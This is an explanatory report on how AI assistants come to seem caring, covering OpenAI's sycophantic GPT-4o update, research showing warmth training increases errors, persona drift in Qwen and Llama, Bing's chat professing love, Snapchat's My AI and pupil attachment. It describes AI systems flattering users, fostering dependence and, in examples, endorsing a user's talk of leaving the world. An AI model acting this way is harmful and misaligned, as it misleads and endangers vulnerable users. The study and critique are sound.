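OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the later account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

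To see how that can happen, imagine that a user asks about a plan to resign tomorrow without another job. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.92 to 0.63. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.60. Nobody at the company would have had to decide that flattery was desirable. (These scores and weights are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.)

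A thumbs-up also comes from the person the reply has just pleased. A paid rater has no stake in the resignation plan and might notice that the reply doesn't address how the user will pay rent. The user may not notice the omission for months, and few people go back to an old conversation to change their rating.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were not required to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. The company was researching emotional reliance, which is dependence on an assistant for comfort or company that begins to displace other people or daily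 life, but it had not yet made this research part of the release process.

The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the unease of a few testers. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to block releases over problems with a model's personality, even when the A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

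The accounts are good evidence of how the company made the decision, since they describe its own mistakes, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed only the thumbs data. The company also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Training for warmth alone

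An update with several changes can't show what warmth does by itself. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated its effect by training models on warmer versions of ordinary replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT in a warmer style, without changing their content. They instructed it to use empathy, reassurance, validation of the user's feelings, the inclusive "we", and the tone of someone speaking to a trusted friend. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reproduces the instructions.

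The researchers trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies. The models became much warmer within two passes through this fairly small dataset, and then their warmth levelled off. So little training may have been enough partly because models have already learned a caring voice from their original training text and only need to use it more often.

Each model then answered questions with checkable answers, before and after the training. The questions tested general knowledge, medical knowledge, and resistance to common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than this average.)

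| Situation | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| User also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User also expresses admiration for the model or defers to it | 5.2 |
| User also states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User also states a wrong belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The row on sadness is the most relevant to the pupil. Suppose she types that she has felt awful since Friday, and adds that she thinks Lady Macbeth murders King Duncan (in the play, Macbeth does it). The study suggests that a helper trained to be warm would be more likely to agree with her than an otherwise identical helper without that training would be, particularly because she is upset.

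The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest one scored lower on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the increase in errors. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these made about as many errors as the original models or fewer. The extra errors therefore seem to come from warmth rather than from retraining itself.

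The reason warmth causes errors is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are trying to be kind, so a model trained on human text may learn warmth and agreement together. Another possibility is that raters reward warmth over correctness. The replies in this experiment were rewritten without raters and under instructions to keep every fact, so the results fit the first explanation better. Raters could still have taught the models to link warmth with agreement during earlier post-training.

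All five models are now old, and companies may use more careful methods to make a model warm. People may also rarely share something sad while asking a factual question, in which case the study overstates the everyday risk. But the finding is a problem for any developer that assumes it can adjust warmth without affecting what the assistant tells people. It also matters to operators, because asking for warmth in a system prompt sometimes increased errors too, though less consistently.

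### When the assistant slips out of character

The caring tone described so far is part of the character that developers trained. Some of the most intimate replies may instead come from persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from that character during a conversation.

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to measure this. They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, the kind of emotional problems people take to a therapist, and philosophical questions about AI. Other language models played the users, though a human checked that the transcripts read naturally. The researchers measured the model's position on the axis after each reply.

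All three models stayed close to their usual assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. Requests for a checklist or for edits to a text kept a model in that persona. Messages that disclosed something painful, such as one about taking a pottery class with hands that shook badly, led it to depart from the persona.

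A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from one reply to the next. If the same is true of the homework helper, talking about the pupil's quarrel would draw it away from its usual character, and her next request for a tighter sentence would pull it back. If she talked only about the quarrel for twenty minutes, there would be less to pull it back.

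The researchers also examined a few conversations closely. One simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience, said they were afraid to tell anyone else, and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen wrote, "I will be with you forever". Llama at first told another user that its main goal was to provide assistance, but later wrote, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". When that user wrote of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and failed to recognise an emergency.

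To prevent this, Lu and colleagues developed a correction called activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis and intervenes only when the model falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the list of numbers the model has computed, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along that axis, and τ (tau) is the minimum. Suppose v has length 1, the minimum is 10 and the model is at 7. The expression after the dot is then −3, and subtracting −3 copies of v adds 3, which brings the model back to 10. If the model is at 12, the expression is 0 and nothing changes. The steering in the trial by Kirk and colleagues instead added the same amount all the time.

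The researchers set the minimum at about the assistant's typical position and applied the correction in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations, Qwen still offered support but encouraged the user to connect with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

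This is promising, but the evidence for capping in emotional conversations consists of a few examples. The researchers replayed the simulated users' messages exactly, although someone who had received a different reply might have written something else. They used no leading commercial models, because the method requires access to a model's internal workings. A study with real users is needed to show whether the drift happens as reliably when the distress is real.

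An assistant would stay warm under capping, because the character that capping restores is already friendly. In these examples, it still comforted people but stopped suggesting a unique and permanent bond. Drift may help explain why an assistant declares devotion late at night, but the homework helper had probably not drifted far when it wrote "I'm here for you" in its first reply to the pupil's news.

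### What developers are aiming for

Developers want their assistants to have some warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues cite documents in which OpenAI describes training models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic describes a "warm relationship" with users. Training for these traits is called character or persona training, and it shapes how an assistant responds as well as what it knows.

The strongest case for sounding caring concerns people in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with guidance from mental health experts to recognise distress better and direct people to crisis services. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that it should do this "while still using language that feels supportive and grounding". Someone who has just admitted to something frightening might take a bare list of phone numbers as a dismissal. A cold tone has drawbacks in ordinary conversations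 too, as the goodbyes to the coldest version in the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggest.

In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, says the goal is for the assistant to be warm without appearing to have an inner life. She acknowledges that a model's behaviour reflects both deliberate decisions and how those decisions generalise, which can be unintended.

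OpenAI sets out its intentions in a public document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool" and ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Users can override the lowest-ranking instructions just by implication. For example, asking for a realistic pirate permits swearing. Neither users nor operators can override root-level rules, which rank highest.

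In the same month, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which it says discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. Its examples cover loneliness, relationship advice and emotional closeness. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped the company define unhealthy attachment. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* added a commitment to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or time spent in ways that don't benefit them.

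OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stricter rules for users under 18. Since August 2026, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. It is hard to say whether "I'm so sorry" breaks the last rule. Taken literally, it claims a feeling, but people also use it as a set phrase, like "Dear" at the start of a letter.

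Anthropic has also tried to discourage attachment. A reader's comment on *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes an instruction that Claude should take special care not to let users develop "emotional attachment to, dependence on, or inappropriate familiarity with" it. The reader objects that a model that behaves like a person but learns to prevent closeness and avoid attachment might learn something like sociopathy. The rule could also be hardest on users who have no other relationships. The worry about sociopathy is speculative, but the warmth study shows that training a model in one manner can change its behaviour in unintended ways.

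Written rules affect users only if training and testing enforce them. OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update.

Even without such failures, developers keep adjusting the tone. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of its GPT-5.2 Instant model to make ChatGPT more conversational. Less than three weeks later, it updated the same model to be "more measured and grounded in tone". Users can also adjust the warmth in ChatGPT's settings. A pupil using her school's homework helper may have no such setting, and would then get whatever tone the developer's training and the school's instructions produce.

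## How can an operator cause a relationship it never planned?

An assistant's manner usually comes from the company that trained the model, not from the operator. The four 2024 models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had such similar manners that switching suppliers would have made little difference, though newer models differ more.

The inherited manner can also change after the operator has chosen the model. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that a November 2025 update made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational. An operator that moves to a new version of a model can get a new tone without changing its own instructions.

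Some inherited phrases suit the developer's product better than the operator's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over real people. The reply encourages the user to see other people, but it also includes the line "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud". OpenAI may be happy to offer that, but if a school's homework helper writes the same sentence, the school has made a promise that nobody there discussed.

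### What the operator adds

Operators then add features of their own, usually for good reasons.

| Feature | Ordinary reason for it | How it can feed perceived care |
|---|---|---|
| Open text box | Pupils can ask about any part of their work | They can also type about anything else and get a fitting reply |
| Name and voice | A named helper is less intimidating | Users start to think of it as somebody |
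| Cross-session memory, which carries facts into later conversations | Pupils needn't explain their course again | A question about last week's quarrel resembles a friend's interest |
| Encouragement | Beginners give up easily | Praise for the work can feel like affection for the person |
| Availability at night | Pupils do homework in the evening | It answers when friends and family are asleep |
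| Reminders to return | Regular practice helps people learn | "We haven't seen you this week" can feel like being missed |
| Success measures such as session length | The operator wants to know whether people use the product | Long personal conversations count as success |

The text box matters most, because without it nobody could confide anything. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) describes a student who asked a language model to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. The student was asking for help with writing, which many school assistants are meant to provide.

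Interviews also provide some evidence that constant availability can contribute to an unplanned relationship. Manoli and colleagues spoke to a 37-year-old man who first asked ChatGPT for general medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and later confided in it about how he was coping. Another man pointed out that no human could tolerate someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day.

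The evidence that voice and memory make people attached to an assistant is weaker than their reputation suggests. Neither had much effect in the month-long trials described earlier, though both trials were far shorter than a school year.

MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, replaced "Raina", the named character in its student chatbot, with a neutral "AI Learning Assistant" to avoid the risk of using a name. O'Keefe, a product manager there, describes the change in *Student companionship and responsible AI in schools* and writes that the concern is rarely about one conversation and builds up gradually. The company gives no figures on how often the problem arose with Raina or on whether the change helped.

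Encouragement doesn't always convince people that they are cared for. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text, one with a tutor presented as human and one with a tutor presented as AI. The same person wrote the replies in both. Students liked both tutors, but many doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. The paper also cites a 2009 study in which some students dismissed a computer's praise because they assumed it praised everybody.

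Students in the 2026 experiment also said their messages to the "AI" were more direct and businesslike, which leaves less room for confiding. The sample was small, and the "human" tutor's higher ratings for personal connection were not statistically significant after correction. The participants were also university students who had just met a human tutor, a comparison that a fifteen-year-old working alone doesn't have. Still, the study is a good reason to expect that many pupils will never feel cared for by a homework helper.

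### A helper told to be friendly, patient and encouraging

Suppose the system prompt of the school's homework helper says only, "Be friendly, patient and encouraging." The school has also turned on memory so that pupils don't have to keep naming their set texts.

On Sunday, the pupil mentions the quarrel while asking about her *Macbeth* introduction. In her next message, she says her friend told everyone else first and that she feels stupid for crying about it. On Tuesday, she opens the helper again for French. The table links phrases from the three replies to the choices that most likely produced them.

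| Reply | Phrase | Whose choice? |
|---|---|---|
| First | "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful." | The developer's. Its training makes sympathy likely even with no system prompt. |
| First | "I'm here for you." | Both. The developer trained a supportive manner, and the school asked for a friendly one. |
| Second | "It makes sense that hearing it from other people hurt most." | The developer's. The model validates her feeling, using a detail that she supplied. |
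| Second | "You're handling this so well. Take all the time you need." | Mainly the school's. It asked for encouragement and patience, with essays in mind. |
| Third | "Welcome back! Did you two make up?" | Mainly the school's. It switched on memory without limiting it to schoolwork. |
| Third | "You can talk to me anytime." | Both. The model offers support readily, and the school leaves the helper on all night. |

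None of the assistant's replies suggests that the pupil talk to her sister or a teacher. The school gave the assistant no instructions about upset pupils, and the developer's training for emergencies may not cover a quarrel between friends. The school and the developer could each reasonably have thought that the other had dealt with it.

A language model doesn't label its phrases by origin, so the right-hand column is an informed guess. The school could check it by sending the pupil's messages to the model many times, with and without the system prompt, and counting how often each phrase appears. Imagine these results for "I'm here for you", with a plainer model added for comparison:

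| | No system prompt | "Be friendly, patient and encouraging" |
|---|---|---|
| Plainer model | 0% | 10% |
| The school's model | 20% | 60% |

In this invented example, the school's model alone accounts for 20 percentage points and the instruction alone for 10, but together they produce 60. The other 30 points appear only when a warm model is instructed to be warm. Nobody can divide those points fairly between the developer and the school, because removing either cause would remove all of them. The school may have expected a much plainer program when it wrote the instruction.

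### Bing's search chat, February 2023

Soon after Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing, which included a chat built on OpenAI's technology, it learned that a search tool could end up doing things far removed from search. Microsoft's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, was mostly positive, reporting that 71% of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs-up and that people were asking several questions per session.

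In the post, Microsoft also said that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chat could adopt a style that Microsoft hadn't intended. The company thought this was partly because the model tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages. It expected most people would never see this style.

The following day, The New York Times published a widely read counterexample, Roose's (2023) column *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Roose described how the search chat declared its love for him, then tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*, quotes one of its lines, "You're married, but you're not happy".

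Roose wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere", but Microsoft had said such replies took a lot of prompting. Both could be right, because a chatbot's persona can drift gradually over a long personal conversation, even if no message asks for a declaration of love.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. It said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Bing also had to clear the conversation after each session, so the model started afresh.

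Users soon asked Microsoft to allow longer chats again. In a post four days after the limit began, Microsoft admitted that its internal testing would not typically have revealed such long conversations. It gradually relaxed the limit. By 1 June, users could have 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

Microsoft had released a search product that could profess love, and it found out about the long conversations only from the people having them. The conversation disturbed Roose rather than comforting him, so this isn't a case of perceived care. The demand for longer chats doesn't prove that anyone was attached either, since long research sessions also need more than five turns.

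### My AI, at the top of the friends list

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, launched its chatbot, My AI, ten days after Microsoft set those limits. Snap's *Say Hi to My AI* (2023) suggested using the chatbot for birthday gift ideas, a hiking trip, a recipe or a haiku about cheese. It also told users not to share secrets with My AI or rely on it for advice.

The design of the app worked against that warning. Fortune (2023) reported that Snap pinned My AI in the chat tab above users' conversations with their friends, so a teenager who opened Snapchat to tell a friend a secret would see the chatbot first. *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot* (Papachristou, 2023) reported that Snap had also trained it to display a "unique tone and personality". Users could give it a name.

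Snap offered My AI only to paying subscribers at first, then to everyone in April 2023. Snap's *SPS 2023* (2023) announced that users could design a cartoon avatar for it, bring it into group chats and send it photos. As evidence that people loved it, the company cited nearly two million messages a day. That number would rise whether people were asking about films or telling My AI their secrets. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, objects that My AI is "built for engagement" and that users must pay for a subscription to remove it.

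By June 2023, 72% of British teenagers who go online had used Snapchat's My AI, according to a report cited in *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025). The paper's own survey of 303 pupils at five Belgian secondary schools found that about 70% had used it. The pupils' reactions were mild, however. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), positive feelings after a chat, such as enthusiasm, averaged 2.04, and negative ones, such as distress, averaged 1.58. Younger adolescents were more likely to use My AI and felt more positive about it.

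The survey had no questions about whether pupils felt understood or cared for, and a few could have had much stronger feelings than the average. Still, the results suggest that putting a chatbot among people's friends isn't enough to make most people treat it as a friend.

Snap's My AI is a disputable example of an unplanned relationship. Vanhoffelen and colleagues describe it as designed to meet young people's need for social support, while Snap's announcement presented it as a source of recipes and gift ideas. Its name, avatar and place among the user's friends make the researchers' description plausible.

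In January 2025, the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) announced that the US agency had referred to the Justice Department a complaint about My AI's risks to young users. The statement gave no details of the harm, and Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025) quotes Snap's response that the agency "lacks concrete evidence". The *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) called the meeting that approved the referral "farcical".

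### How many pupils might this affect?

The best available starting point is OpenAI's estimate from October 2025. The company said that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". (The same post gives 0.15% for users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is a separate estimate.) If the attachment figure held for a homework helper with 100,000 pupils using it each week, the result would be

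100,000 × 0.0015 = 150 pupils a week.

Over a 38-week school year, the total number of attached pupils could be anywhere from 150, if the same pupils stay attached throughout, to 5,700, if they are different every week.

The rate may not transfer to a homework helper. ChatGPT's users can talk about anything, while most pupils open a homework helper because they have homework, and some will be careful about what they type on a school account. Both would lower the rate. But pupils are younger than most ChatGPT users, which would raise the rate if adolescents are more prone to attachment. OpenAI's figure also describes its models and users in late 2025, and the company warned that the figure might change materially.

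Attachment is also hard to detect. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even a good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 pupils are attached, and a classifier finds 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07% of the other 99,900, that adds 70 more. The total is again 150, but nearly half of those pupils aren't attached, and the classifier has missed 20 who are.

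OpenAI was also looking for something more serious than perceived care. Its example of a worrying pattern is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The girl who went to bed comforted after talking about her friend would not fit that description. So even if the estimate of heightened attachment is right, far more than 150 pupils could feel that a helper cares about them.

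### What school operators have published

Data from schools could settle much of this, but operators of tutoring and school assistants have published very little, and there appears to be no public count of pupils who became attached to one. The most useful records come from Securly, which filters and monitors pupils' internet use and also offers its own chatbot. Klein reports Securly's analysis of nearly 1.2 million interactions with AI in more than 1,300 American school districts between December 2025 and February 2026.

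Securly flagged about 2% of the interactions, more than 24,000, as possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, compared with 0.4% of pupils' internet searches. Securly's chief executive said it was too early to explain the difference and that the company's system for checking AI conversations was new. The analysis had no category for attachment, so a pupil who thanked a chatbot every night for being her only friend might not appear in it.

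In the same records, ChatGPT accounted for 42% of pupils' interactions with assistants on school technology, Securly's own chatbot for 28%, Gemini for 21%, and MagicSchool, SchoolAI and other educational tools for the remaining 9%. The sample covers only Securly's customers, but it suggests that a school worried about its homework helper should also look at the general assistants it allows.

The company behind Alongside, a chatbot that schools offer for pupils' well-being, has published more about personal conversations. EdSurge's *Students’ AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025) reports that 41% of students chose to share a summary of their chat and their goals with a school counsellor in the 2024–25 school year. The figure comes from the company itself and reflects well on it. Still, because the company expects pupils to talk about their troubles, it tracks what happens next, which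 the operator of an essay helper has no obvious reason to do.

EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students* describes a survey by Linewize, a digital safety company, in which 45% of school leaders said they had seen pupils become emotionally attached to AI. Linewize has a commercial interest in such worries, and the leaders may have been thinking of companion apps. Attachment could also be rare and still produce this result. At OpenAI's rate, a school with 1,000 pupils using an assistant would have one or two such pupils in a typical week, and a school leader would only have to notice one to answer yes.

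### Why operators miss it

Before launch, a school or supplier will probably test a homework helper with questions about homework. A tester asks for help with a *Macbeth* introduction, checks the advice and moves on to fractions. The tester has no personal conflict to bring up, and stops before the later replies in which many human-like behaviours first appear. Sympathetic replies are also harder to mark than answers about fractions. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to people in distress or emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

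After the launch, the usual measures can make attachment look like success. Suppose 1,000 pupils use the helper for an average of 10 minutes a day. Ten of them then start confiding in it for two hours each evening, while the other 990 carry on as before. The new average is

(990 × 10 + 10 × 120) ÷ 1,000 = 11.1 minutes.

The operator sees an 11% rise in use. Satisfaction may rise as well, because those ten pupils like the helper very much. They have no reason to complain, and their parents may think they are working.

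An operator can easily overlook the warning signs in users' messages. OpenAI says that signs of a risk of self-harm or violence can be spread over many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. Attachment is probably even harder to spot. A user who writes "Thanks, you always know what to say" might be growing attached to the assistant, or might only be thanking it for help with a paragraph on Lady Macbeth.

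Operators may also assume that the developer has checked whether users become emotionally attached to the model, but it might not have. The New York Times reports that OpenAI had never studied this in ChatGPT users before its month-long trial with MIT. In October 2025, the company said that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. But even a thorough test of the model would not cover how it behaves with the school's system prompt, memory settings and fifteen-year-old students.

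### Does it matter that nobody intended it?

Some critics doubt that such relationships are unplanned. Shi and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to increase time spent, messages sent and return visits, and that these incentives lead them to train agreeable, flattering systems that people become attached to. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a similar allegation in his case, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it encouraged and validated whatever he expressed.

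Microsoft cut its chats to five turns within days of a bad report, which suggests it cared about more than engagement. Yet it also welcomed the unplanned use. In a post, Microsoft admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people using a search engine for social entertainment, and called this a great example of new technology "finding product-market-fit".

O'Keefe points out that schools have less to gain from long conversations than companies that compete for users' time. But a supplier that wants a school to renew its contract may well point to how much pupils use the product, and the ten pupils who confide in it every evening raise that figure.

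The example of the ten pupils also shows how attachment could spread without anyone wanting it. The supplier might test two versions of the helper and find that the second, which is slightly warmer, produces the extra 1.1 minutes. If it keeps whichever version has longer sessions, it will keep the one that more pupils become attached to. After ten such decisions, the helper could be very good at getting people attached to it, even though every employee could truthfully say they were trying to make a useful homework tool.

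The operator's intentions don't change how the replies feel to the pupil, so Shi and colleagues want rules to depend on what a system does in practice rather than what its maker designed it to do. Intentions still help predict what the operator will do next. An operator that didn't know about the relationship may act once somebody shows it the conversations, but one that rewards long sessions is likely to undo its own corrections unless it also changes what it measures.

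An operator that launches a friendly, always-available helper today may not want pupils to become attached to it, but it can no longer say that such attachment was unforeseeable. In February 2023, Microsoft could plausibly say that it hadn't expected people to use a search engine this way. Since then, OpenAI has published an estimate of attachment among its users, and MagicSchool has retired a named character because of the risk.

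## What good and what harm come of it?

People who have formed a relationship with an assistant usually describe it as good for them. In the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where ChatGPT is the product members mention most, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% a net harm. They also counted particular benefits and problems:

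| What the writer mentioned | Share of posts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% | 184 |
| Better mental health | 6.2% | 93 |
| Emotional dependency | 9.5% | 143 |
| Losing touch with reality | 4.6% | 69 |
| Avoiding real relationships | 4.3% | 65 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% | 26 |

This sample of top-ranked posts probably understates harm, because people who were miserable when they gave up an AI partner have little reason to stay and write about it, and other members have little reason to upvote such posts. The figures are more useful for showing what can happen than for estimating how often it does.

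### Company at three in the morning

The benefit with the best evidence is feeling heard. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in their labelling experiment that a reply people know comes from an AI can make them feel about as heard as one from a human stranger.

An assistant can also play the other person in a conversation that someone dreads. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2024) built a practice tool on a language model and tested it with 40 people. Some practised arguments with the tool, while others studied lecture material on the same theory of conflict. Everyone then had a live dispute with someone working for the researchers. Those who had practised used 67% fewer moves that escalate a conflict than the others did, and about twice as many cooperative ones.

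The study was small, and the tool gave expert feedback that a homework helper wouldn't. If the pupil who quarrelled with her friend asks the helper to play the friend, a model trained to be agreeable may forgive her after one apology, though the real friend may not.

The third benefit is help when nobody else is awake. One forum member wrote that an AI "pulled me back" when they would otherwise have gone off the rails. Such testimony can't establish what would have happened without the AI. But at three in the morning, the realistic alternative to an assistant may be lying awake alone, rather than talking to the good friend critics often compare it with.

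### Feeling better and getting better

Studies by Raveendhran and Foulk and by Kirk and colleagues found that support from an AI can bring immediate relief, but a benefit over weeks is much harder to find. A month of warm replies had no detectable effect on psychosocial health, and the heaviest users in the trial by OpenAI and MIT were lonelier than the rest.

These results don't conflict, because people can feel better about a problem without solving it. If talking to the helper calms the pupil enough to ring her friend on Monday, the comfort has helped to end the quarrel. But suppose she would have rung anyway because she couldn't bear the silence. If the helper makes it bearable, the quarrel may last another fortnight. She would report the same relief on a questionnaire on Sunday night in both cases.

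An average of zero after a month could also hide both outcomes, with some people ringing their friends and others putting it off.

### Trusting the advice

People trust a friend's advice partly because they assume the friend wants things to go well for them. Someone who thinks an assistant cares about them may trust its advice for the same reason.

Experiments support parts of this mechanism. Warmth made models less accurate in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, and it slightly raised people's reliance on the AI in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. There is no good evidence of how often people are harmed by following bad advice from an assistant that seemed to care.

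According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. If the allegation is accurate, the spiritual guidance may have made him trust the medical advice more than it deserved.

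### Secrets in a company's records

Confiding in an assistant feels like telling one listener, but the words go into a company's records. If the pupil tells her older sister about the quarrel, the sister may gossip, but she can't produce a word-for-word transcript two years later. The record also contains things about the friend, who never agreed to have them recorded.

The first half of this mechanism has fair support, since people interviewed by Cao and colleagues said that a chatbot's apparent empathy led them to share more. There is less evidence about what happens to them afterwards. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies reviewed millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes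 another proposed class action, about OpenAI's collection of children's data. Several states have made similar allegations.

Complete privacy would also have a drawback, because nobody at the school or the company could notice from a conversation that a pupil is in danger.

### Fewer conversations with other people

Shi and colleagues argue that people share their feelings partly to calm down, but that sharing them is also one of the main ways people become close. If the pupil tells her sister about the quarrel, the sister might describe one of her own and come to the pupil next time. If the pupil tells the helper instead, it can offer as much sympathy, but the sisters become no closer. Shi and colleagues also worry that people who confide less in others get less practice at it.

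The month-long ChatGPT trial supports part of this argument. Personal conversations made people more likely to say they would choose an AI as their confidant.

For some people, the effect may be the opposite. A forum member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to people was exhausting because their mind kept searching for signs of hostility. They said their mind was calm when they talked to the AI, and that these conversations left them with more energy for their human friends. The pupil has more to lose than the forum member did, because she already has a sister who listens.

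### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A user can also become attached to a particular model, which the company can change or remove. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI considered GPT-5 better at most things, but many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

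About one in six of the sampled forum posts was about coping with model updates and loss. One member called the week without GPT-4o "crushing in a way I was not expecting" and counted the day it returned among the five best of their life. Another, whose AI had also gone and come back, said it had felt as if a good friend had died with no chance to say goodbye.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adjust their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. The company had since used their feedback in newer models and added settings for tone. It wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

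That 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o by then, so its share among those who had the choice was higher. Not all of them were attached to it, and some may just have liked how it wrote.

The cause is clearer here than for the other harms, because the model disappeared on a known date, users had not chosen to lose it, and they described their distress soon afterwards. Nobody knows how many people grieved, or for how long.

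Keeping the old model available would not have pleased everyone, though. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes a group of California lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o is a defective product. The families behind those suits see the warmth that forum members missed as part of the defect.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale at the pupil's school. If the supplier switches models over half-term, she may come back to a helper that seems cold towards her. The school would have no reason to warn her, because as far as it knows she uses the helper only for essays.

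### Adam Raine

The most serious alleged harm is failure in a crisis. A reply that treats the user's feelings as reasonable does little damage when the user is hurt about a quarrel, but it can be dangerous when the user feels that life isn't worth living. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

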